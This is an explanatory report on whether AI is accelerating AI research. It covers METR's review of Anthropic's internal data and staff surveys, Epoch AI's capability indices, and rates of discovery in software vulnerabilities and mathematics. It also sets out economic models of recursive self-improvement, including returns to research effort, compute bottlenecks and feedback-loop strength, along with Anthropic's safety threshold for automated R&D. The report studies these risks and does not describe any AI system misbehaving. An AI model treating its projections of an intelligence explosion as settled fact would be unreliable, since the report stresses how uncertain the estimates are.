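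METR also thought the wording could have encouraged low answers. Employees read in the survey that it was one of the company's main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them about it. The company then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected to Anthropic counting that as a no. METR saw no sign that the company had strongly pressured anyone, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations. However, Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and an employee may find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than on a form.

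METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any credible report of the model automating a field of research. It also objected to the argument behind the survey, because an AI system could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people kept control of the overall direction. Progress might then be far faster, even though research still depended on people and no researcher had been fully replaced.

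METR recommended surveying more people and letting them give any percentage as an answer. For questions about productivity, it suggested asking managers or people who study productivity, because they might judge the value of a colleague's work more soberly than the colleague would.

### Estimating the gain from the amount of code

Researchers can also count what people produced instead of asking them what they gained. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree.

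Kwa's conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and that agents don't use more lines for the same job. If agents write twice as many lines as a person would, eight times as much code is only four times as much programming.

### Why a twelvefold gain for one person is not a twelvefold gain for the company

Even perfectly accurate reports from individuals can't simply be applied to a company. Some of the work in a research project happens outside any one person's tasks, such as waiting for a training run to finish or for several teams to agree on a plan. By Amdahl's law, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s* and leaves the rest unchanged, then

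overall speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 60 days of that work 12 times faster. Those 60 days shrink to five, while the other 40 stay the same. The project then takes 45 days, which is about 2.2 times as fast.

| Assumed share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 12 times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time |
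|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 5.7 times | 10 times |

At 30% or 60%, the result would change little even if the staff estimate of 12 were far too low, because the unchanged work takes up most of the time. At 90%, it would change much more. The result for 60% is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, but this doesn't confirm either number, since 60% is only an assumption.

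If checking AI's output added another ten days, the project would take 55 days and the speed-up would fall further, to 1.8 times.

It is also easy to put the wrong share into the formula. The 60% is the share of time that people spent on the tasks before they had AI. In the example, those tasks now take only five of the 45 days, or 11%. A researcher who spends 60% of her current 40-hour week on tasks that AI makes 12 times faster does work that would have taken 24 × 12 + 16 = 304 hours without AI, and could report being 7.6 times as fast. Much of that work, like the academic's website, would not have been worth doing without AI. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys count their gains in this way.

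On these assumptions, a company would need AI to speed up about 98% of its original work by a factor of 12 for its projects to go ten times as fast. The remaining 2% would then take up a fifth of the time.

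## Measurements of whether AI progress has sped up

If AI speeds up a company's research, the company's models should also start improving faster. Researchers can look for this in the models' test scores, without relying on people's impressions of their own productivity. This requires scores that cover several years, but few benchmarks last that long, because old models fail nearly every question on hard tests and new models correctly answer nearly every question on easy ones.

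### How a capability index works

A capability index gets round this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI describes how it built such an index for mathematics. Each model has an ability, *θ*, and each question has a difficulty, *b*. Another number, *a*, measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model's chance of answering correctly is

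*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If *a* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a model two units above has an 88% chance. Software searches for the values that best match the models' answers.

The models don't all have to be run on the same tests, as long as the tests have some models in common. Suppose an old model was run only on an easy test, a new model only on a hard one, and a model from the years between on both. The middle model's two scores show how much harder the hard test is, so the software can place all three models on one scale.

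Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, to match its main index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so these scores don't imply that GPT-5 is 15% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Whether AI progress has sped up can depend on the scale used to measure it. If METR's time horizon doubles at equal intervals, from one hour to two, four and then eight, each gain in hours is larger than the last, but the doubling time stays the same. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of the time horizon, so steady doubling counts as steady progress, and progress speeds up only if the doubling time shortens.

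### Measuring a change of pace

Researchers can estimate an acceleration by fitting one straight line to models' scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the later slope by the earlier one. If a company's models gained 10 points a year before the date and 19 points a year after it, the acceleration is 1.9.

Comparing the slope of AI progress before and after a chosen date can mislead. When the later period is short, a few models determine its slope. An analyst who picks the date because the line seems to bend there will tend to exaggerate the bend. A single jump can also look like a steeper slope. Suppose models gain 10 points a year, but one new model adds a one-time 9 points on top of that. The gain that year is 19 points, the same as with a 1.9-fold acceleration, but the next year it falls back to 10.

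In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to test for acceleration without choosing a shape for the trend in advance. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early results, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly those of the following six months. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures of AI progress: ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index.

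A pair of straight lines fit those three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves fit almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine an exact growth rate. It also couldn't attribute the faster improvement to reasoning alone, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time.

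AI is very unlikely to have caused that speed-up by doing the research, because the speed-up began in 2024. At Anthropic, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the merged code before February 2025. The scores rose faster after people found a better way to train models. A faster rise in scores is therefore not enough to show that AI is speeding up AI research.

The pace among released models has been fairly steady since then. In later updates, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score has risen by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, depending on the starting month. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

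The growth rate of several companies' combined revenue can rise even when no single company's growth rate does. Todd puts the revenue growth of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in 2026 up to when he wrote. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. At those rates, the two companies' combined revenue grows about fourfold a year when Anthropic has a tenth of it and almost sevenfold when Anthropic has half, without either company speeding up.

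### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal records to find out whether the company's progress had sped up and how much AI had contributed. According to thezvi, who quotes METR's report, Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of past efficiency gains, headcounts, and figures for computing and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on a wide range of topics. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data because it was too sensitive.

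METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It still relied heavily on Anthropic's staff, particularly two employees who collected data, carried out analysis and commented on METR's work. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at the company about measuring Anthropic's acceleration.

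The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, says Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

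METR also based its overall judgement on interviews and on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version. METR concludes that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Even a threefold speedup would be far below the tenfold acceleration that would refute the speed claim.

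The estimate depends on models that the public hasn't seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. Scores kept rising in these newer models after Claude Mythos, which makes it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. According to thezvi, somebody could still argue that from the released models alone.

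Anthropic had published estimates lower than METR's 1.9 times in the system cards for two released models. The Opus 5.5 card, published about six weeks before METR's report, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the Haiku 5.5 card put it at about 1.7. The differences don't show that progress sped up within those weeks, because the Opus figure was a minimum and, according to METR's explanation reported by Infobae, METR's figure is higher than Haiku's because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

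METR hadn't expected to find such a large speedup, for reasons it gives in its summary, which uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. Research runs into diminishing returns, and AI progress depends heavily on growing amounts of computing power. If that growth doesn't speed up, everything else has to speed up more than overall progress does. Suppose half of the earlier progress came from more computing power and half from better methods. If computing power keeps contributing 0.5 and the total rises from 1 to 1.9, better methods must contribute 1.4, or 2.8 times as much as before.

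Most of the METR staff who worked on the project now accept the rough doubling, though they still disagree among themselves. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. The estimate is slightly more credible because people who expected a small effect changed their minds after seeing the data.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

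METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was already using more computing power each year before October 2025, so computing power could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up. This finding covers only computing power used for training. A company could also speed up its research by giving its staff more chips for experiments.

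Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. For October 2026, its best guess is that Anthropic's own use of AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) describes this more loosely as the share that "could be" due to AI, which fairly reflects METR's uncertainty.

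The 80% applies to the acceleration, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace is *A* times the old one and AI accounts for a share *s* of the increase, then

pace without AI = 1 + (1 − *s*)(*A* − 1)

If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace (*A* = 1.9) and AI accounts for 80% of the increase (*s* = 0.8), then AI contributes 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and other causes contribute 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.18 times its old pace. AI therefore makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9/1.18), well short of a doubling.

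The table shows how much this depends on both numbers. METR also says AI probably accounts for "a majority" of the acceleration, so the table includes a 50% share as a low case.

| Pace compared with before | AI's share of the increase | Pace without AI | Speed-up from AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 50% | 1.15 times | 1.1 times |
| 1.3 times | 80% | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 50% | 1.45 times | 1.3 times |
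| 1.9 times | 80% | 1.18 times | 1.6 times |
| 3 times | 50% | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 times | 80% | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |

This arithmetic assumes that the causes add up. If they multiply, and 80% is AI's share on a logarithmic scale, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, so the assumption makes little difference. A more serious problem is that nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without AI. Its researchers might have chosen different projects, or the company might have hired more engineers.

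Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, and much less by contributing fully autonomously. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Research at Anthropic therefore still depends on people, but AI has noticeably sped it up. AI seems able to have more than a small effect on the pace of research before it can replace researchers.

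A doubling of the pace does not by itself show a compounding loop, which would keep making progress faster. Scores could instead be rising along a new straight line, twice as steep as before. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, and says it may have given them too little weight. But one year of scores from a handful of models is very little evidence for telling a curve from a straight line.

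METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power for training and experiments, and data. It found no sign of any that would stop capabilities from improving over the next 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it is not confident in this finding.

thezvi takes the finding further, writing that there are no clear bottlenecks in the way and that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's finding was only that progress could continue, which is compatible with a steady pace. It treats still faster acceleration as a significant risk. thezvi also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who extends Anthropic's figures on automation and gets Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This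 extends a share of work that Claude models rated themselves, and even if it proved correct, the share wouldn't determine how fast the research went.

### Reasons to doubt the estimate

AECI focuses on tasks whose results are easy to check, and METR acknowledges that this could exaggerate the acceleration. Developers can use reinforcement learning on such tasks much more easily than on, say, choosing a research question. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own measures. The only measure in its study that showed no acceleration used WeirdML, a benchmark that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't trained their models for those conditions, but it also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

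METR also points to possible errors in the other direction. AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effect on real work. Much of the work in AI research also consists of programming tasks that are easy to check, so an index that favours such tasks may be a better guide to what models can do for Anthropic than for a hospital.

A slow baseline could also exaggerate the acceleration. METR says there are reasons to think that Anthropic's progress was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025. If a company normally gains 13 points a year but gained only 10 a year during the comparison period, a later pace of 19 looks like a 1.9-fold acceleration when it is about 1.5 times the normal pace. A company that has fallen behind can also speed up without help from AI, by adopting methods its competitors already found.

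One company's results may not apply to the others. If the whole industry had doubled its pace in October 2025, the best public ECI score should have risen by nearly 30 points over the following year, but it rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by thezvi, replies that companies have more powerful models than they release, and that the acceleration appears only when those models are included.

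That explains part of the difference. But if companies release models a few months after training them, most of a speed-up that began in October 2025 should have reached the public by September 2026. This suggests that Anthropic's doubling is a poor estimate for the industry as a whole, although the two indices contain different tests and so don't directly contradict each other.

The evidence that Anthropic withheld is a harder problem. METR gave the company a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. METR admits that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than it should. This matters most for the 80% figure, because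 Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

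His argument is a good reason to keep training methods secret, but it doesn't help outsiders judge whether AI's share of the acceleration is 80% or 40%. Anthropic also had mixed incentives. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome faster progress, but a high figure would bring the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy.

### Anthropic's threshold for acceleration

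Anthropic reaches this threshold when AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez, the company plans to have taken specific steps by then to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and other internal data, and it said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reports. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described herself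 as a reader of the assessment, thought the models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic soon changed its position. An amended prospectus for its share sale said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, and a second amendment on 10 November said it had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that Anthropic does not consider that model to have met the threshold, but is uncertain.

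Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of research. Both statements also fit METR's central figures. A total acceleration of 1.9 times means nearly two years of progress in one, but if AI accounts for only 80% of the increase, its own effect is about 1.6 times, which is less than a doubling.

### Has the rate of discovery gone up?

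If AI is making research much faster, people outside the AI companies should be making discoveries faster too. METR looked for such a speedup in an August note, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, 2026). AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain despite its checks.

The clearest acceleration was in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit:

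| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | about 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | about 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | about 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | about 2.5 times |

Most of the additional reports for cURL and OpenSSL credit AI in some way, but only a small share of those for Firefox and Microsoft do. The danger has grown less than the number of reports. The more serious kinds of flaw generally increased less. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws that attackers were known to have exploited rose 10% from the previous six months, while the number of all reported flaws rose 45%.

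Mathematics has probably sped up as well, but the change is harder to measure. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers to the main online archive in July 2026, compared with 377 in January, though not every paper contains a discovery. METR also checked several established lists of open problems and found three problems, or parts of problems, that people had solved with AI in 2026. It calls this weak evidence of acceleration.

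METR found no clear acceleration in the third area, making algorithms more efficient, which is the most relevant to AI research. It looked at seven long-running records, including the NanoGPT speedrun, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the speed of a commercial program for solving planning problems. Stockfish has gained an average of about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no recent change of pace. AI has contributed to two of the seven records, NanoGPT and a contest to train an image classifier quickly. In the image contest, an AI system cut the best time by about 23%, an improvement that is not outstanding for that contest.

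METR found this puzzling because AI had recently done well on individual optimisation problems. METR suggests that people may have spent far more money on using AI to look for vulnerabilities, or that models may be better at finding them. Companies may also be making their algorithms more efficient without telling anyone. That would explain why the public record doesn't show the acceleration METR later found at Anthropic, but outsiders can't check this while the evidence is secret.

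The choice of records could also explain some of the difference. People had already found most of the easy gains in contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun, while a company can switch to something less explored, such as a new kind of training task.

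## Models of how far AI research by AI would speed up progress

The rough doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic could be the start of an explosion or a one-time increase to a new steady pace, depending on the balance of two opposing effects. Better AI adds to the research effort behind the next improvement, but each improvement leaves fewer easy ones to find. Economists developed models of these effects to study technology in general, and several groups have adapted them to AI.

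### The basic growth model

In these models, *A* is the level of AI technology. It usually stands for efficiency, so *A* doubles when researchers find a way to get the same performance from half the computing power. *S* is the amount of research effort. The growth rate of *A* is

growth rate = *c* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

The constant *c* sets the overall pace, and *λ* measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If *λ* is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If *β* is 0.5, the growth rate falls by about 30% each time *A* doubles, unless research effort increases.

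A company with a fixed human staff would therefore progress more and more slowly. AI can change this by adding to the research effort. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *S* doubles too. Because *S* now grows in step with *A*, the equation becomes

growth rate = *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before, so growth speeds up only if *λ* is greater than *β*. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the fifth takes about four and a half months. If *β* is 0.9 instead, the multiplier is about 1.23 and the fifth doubling takes nearly 14 months.

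Growth that keeps accelerating can still take a long time to become fast. With *β* = 0.5, the pace would take nearly seven years and about 33 doublings to reach ten times its starting level. *A* would have to grow by a factor of more than eight billion, and something outside the model would probably stop it before then. With *β* = 0.2, the pace would reach ten times its starting level within two years.

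A loop that slows down can also produce a lot of progress first. Suppose *β* is 0.9, but full automation immediately gives a company 100 times as much research effort as its human staff provided. The pace would jump to 100^0.6, or about 16, times its old level. If *A* had been tripling every year, the pace would fall below ten times its old level after about six weeks, but the first year would still bring about five and a half years' worth of progress at the old rate. Progress keeps speeding up only if *λ* > *β*, but the size of the initial jump may matter more in the first year.

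### Estimating the returns to research effort

Researchers struggle to measure *λ* and *β* separately, but they only need the ratio *λ*/*β*, called the returns to research effort, or *r*. It is the number of times *A* doubles when research effort doubles, and the loop accelerates if *r* is greater than 1. Over a period when both grow steadily,

*r* = growth rate of *A* / growth rate of *S*

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares a new estimate with earlier ones. Eth and Davidson (2025) and Davidson and Houlden (2025) produced two of the earlier estimates for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The others are by Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Ho and Whitfill (2025).

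| Estimate | Kind of software | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models in use | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | – | 1–4 |

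Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1. The value of *r* also depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and measures effort by the number of staff at AI companies, which grows about 2.4-fold, giving an *r* of 1.07. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also count computing power for experiments and assume that total effort triples every year. With their figure for effort and Tadepalli's for efficiency, *r* would be 0.84, and the loop would slow down.

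The efficiency figure is even less certain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining small models, to 10-fold a year, for all the methods that go into a model. If effort triples each year, the lower figure gives an *r* of about 0.4 and the higher one about 2.1. Published estimates can therefore support either side of the argument about an explosion.

### When AI can do only part of the research

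Full automation of AI research is still some way off. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training a model. Tadepalli therefore models a company in which AI does some research tasks and people do the rest.

In this model, AI has to both take over a larger share of the tasks and get more efficient at the tasks it already does. If only efficiency improves, the tasks people still do limit overall progress. Taking over more tasks without becoming more efficient spreads the same chips across more work, so each task gets less AI labour.

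If AI does a share *p* of the tasks, Tadepalli's limit on the speed-up is higher than the one from Amdahl's law:

maximum research effort = (1/(1 − *p*))^2.56 times the human level

The exponent is above 1 because plentiful AI work can partly make up for scarce human work. For example, a team might run a hundred rough experiments instead of asking its best researcher to spend a week choosing one. The limit is about six times the human level when AI does half the tasks and about 370 times when it does 90%. Under Amdahl's law, the limits would be two and ten times. A company would reach these limits only with unlimited AI labour.

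Nobody outside the companies has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates AI's growing share of them from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Each doubling would automate about 60% of the work people still do, given the mix of short and long tasks in METR's collection. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. The returns for AI's share of tasks are then 3.45, well above the required 1, while the returns for efficiency are only 1.07.

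To allow for errors in these figures, Tadepalli randomly drew 200,000 sets of plausible values. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded 1, which would mean an explosion. Tadepalli points out that the 49% is not a probability, because the inputs are too uncertain and come from past data. A firmer result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the draws, so it is more likely than AI's range of skills to prevent an explosion.

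That result is less convincing if research tasks differ in more than length. Tadepalli assumes that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do every task that takes a person up to 12 hours. In the NeurIPS experiment, the agent working on the alarm question did days of engineering but then misjudged the results of a few small tests, which an expert might have understood in an hour. If this kind of judgement doesn't improve as the horizon grows, AI's share of the work could stop rising well before 100%. How much that would slow research depends on how well other work can make up for the missing judgement.

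### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli counts only the chips that run the AI researchers. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and AI can't increase the number of these chips just by thinking faster.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. They consider three cases in which AI can do everything a human researcher does:

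- If *σ* is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing power by designing better experiments or choosing them more carefully. The loop accelerates if *λ* > *β*, as in the basic model.
- If *σ* is exactly 1, the loop accelerates only if (1 − *γ*)*λ* > *β*, where *γ* is the weight of computing power in research. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5, *γ* would have to be below one sixth.
- If *σ* is below 1, the supply of chips puts a limit on research effort, however many AI researchers there are. The loop could then accelerate only if improvements got easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion by themselves.

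One estimate of *σ* is based on the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee, as expected if the two are good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, meaning that when pay rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, computing power per employee rose by about 2.6%. On this evidence, a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an explosion.

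The result reversed when Whitfill and Wu counted experiments instead of computing power. If a company has ten times as much computing power for research as before, but its largest model also takes ten times as much to train, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. Measured this way, experiments have become more expensive relative to researchers, because the largest models have grown so quickly. Companies nevertheless put a growing share of their spending into computing, which suggests that researchers can't easily replace experiments. The estimate for *σ* was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

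The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two figures may define experiments differently, but they are far enough apart to show that outsiders know little about the ratio.

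The disagreement is about whether tests on small models reliably predict what will happen on large ones. If they do, total computing power is the right thing to count. If researchers have to test ideas near full size, the number of full-size experiments matters more. AI researchers might get better at learning from small tests, but they would have to keep improving, because a single improvement wouldn't remove the limit.

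Cunningham and colleagues discuss a 2025 study in which Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining methods had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements therefore seem to help only with more computing power. If so, a company with a fixed number of chips might discover excellent methods that it can't use. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected models to keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well on small models.

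Companies could test whether researchers or computing power limits progress more by giving some teams more researchers and others more chips, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative, asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be subjective, but managers already make similar judgments when they set budgets.

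### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress had already become what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if staff, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. They follow an improvement all the way round the loop. More efficient methods produce a more capable model, the model adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces still more efficient methods. The strength of the loop, *F*, is the product of the three steps:

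*F* = *r* × *e* × *k*

Here *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on Epoch AI's capability index, and *k* measures how much the index rises when methods become more efficient. The acceleration sustains itself if *F* is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues take *r* to be about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put *k* at about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the acceleration to sustain itself, *e* would therefore have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each point.

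For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If research effort quadrupled over those 16 points, each point added about 9%, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. The feedback was therefore too weak to sustain itself, even using a staff estimate that they consider very likely too high.

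This is an average, and recent points may add more than early ones. Anthropic's staff later reported a gain of about 12-fold with the company's best internal model. If their answers are taken literally, the rise from 4 to 12 would pass the 15% threshold if that model was less than about eight points better than Mythos Preview. METR has good reasons to regard these answers as very weak evidence, but they show how quickly the calculation could change.

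The calculation dates from 15 September 2026, seven weeks before METR published its findings on Anthropic, so it does not account for them. In a METR note about the paper, two of its nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft they hope to improve. They also say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. Suppose each improvement leads to further improvements *F* times as large, which lead to others *F*² times as large, and so on. If outside inputs keep growing steadily, the basic model implies that

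long-run pace compared with no feedback = 1 + *F* + *F*² + … = 1/(1 − *F*)

| Strength of the loop, *F* | Long-run pace compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps accelerating |

If the gain is 9% per point and the threshold is 15%, *F* is about 0.6, and the long-run pace is about 2.5 times what it would be without feedback. The formula leaves out the growing computing power used for training, so this isn't a forecast for Anthropic. But it shows that METR's rough doubling is compatible with a feedback loop well below the threshold. Small errors in *F* matter more when it is near 1, since a change from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the final pace.

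*F* might not stay the same either. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development much more than others, which could produce a temporary spurt in progress. For example, if a kernel already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, AI can at most double its speed, and further gains must come from elsewhere. AI is probably most useful where people can easily check results, such as in making models cheaper to run, and less useful for designing new architectures.

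The loop could also accelerate without making AI much better at most other jobs, because it depends only on AI getting better at AI research. If that research consists largely of programming and measurable experiments, models could improve very quickly at mathematics and software but much more slowly at medicine or management. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

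### How long each round takes

The basic model treats improvement as continuous, so *A* can grow without limit before a fixed date. Real improvements come in rounds, because a company has to design, train and test a model before using it to build the next. Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it strictly limits how explosive the growth can be.

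If every round takes three months, only eight rounds fit into two years. Eight finite gains add up to a finite total, however large each gain is, so *A* can't become infinite within two years. *A* can become infinite in a limited time only if the rounds get shorter fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into that time.

Ord illustrates this with a 1985 example by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI. Suppose AI systems do the research on making computers faster, and run on those same computers. The first doubling of speed takes them two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and each later one half as long as the last. These times add up to four years, by which point the speed would be infinite. But somebody has to build and install each new generation of chips, so the time per doubling can't keep halving.

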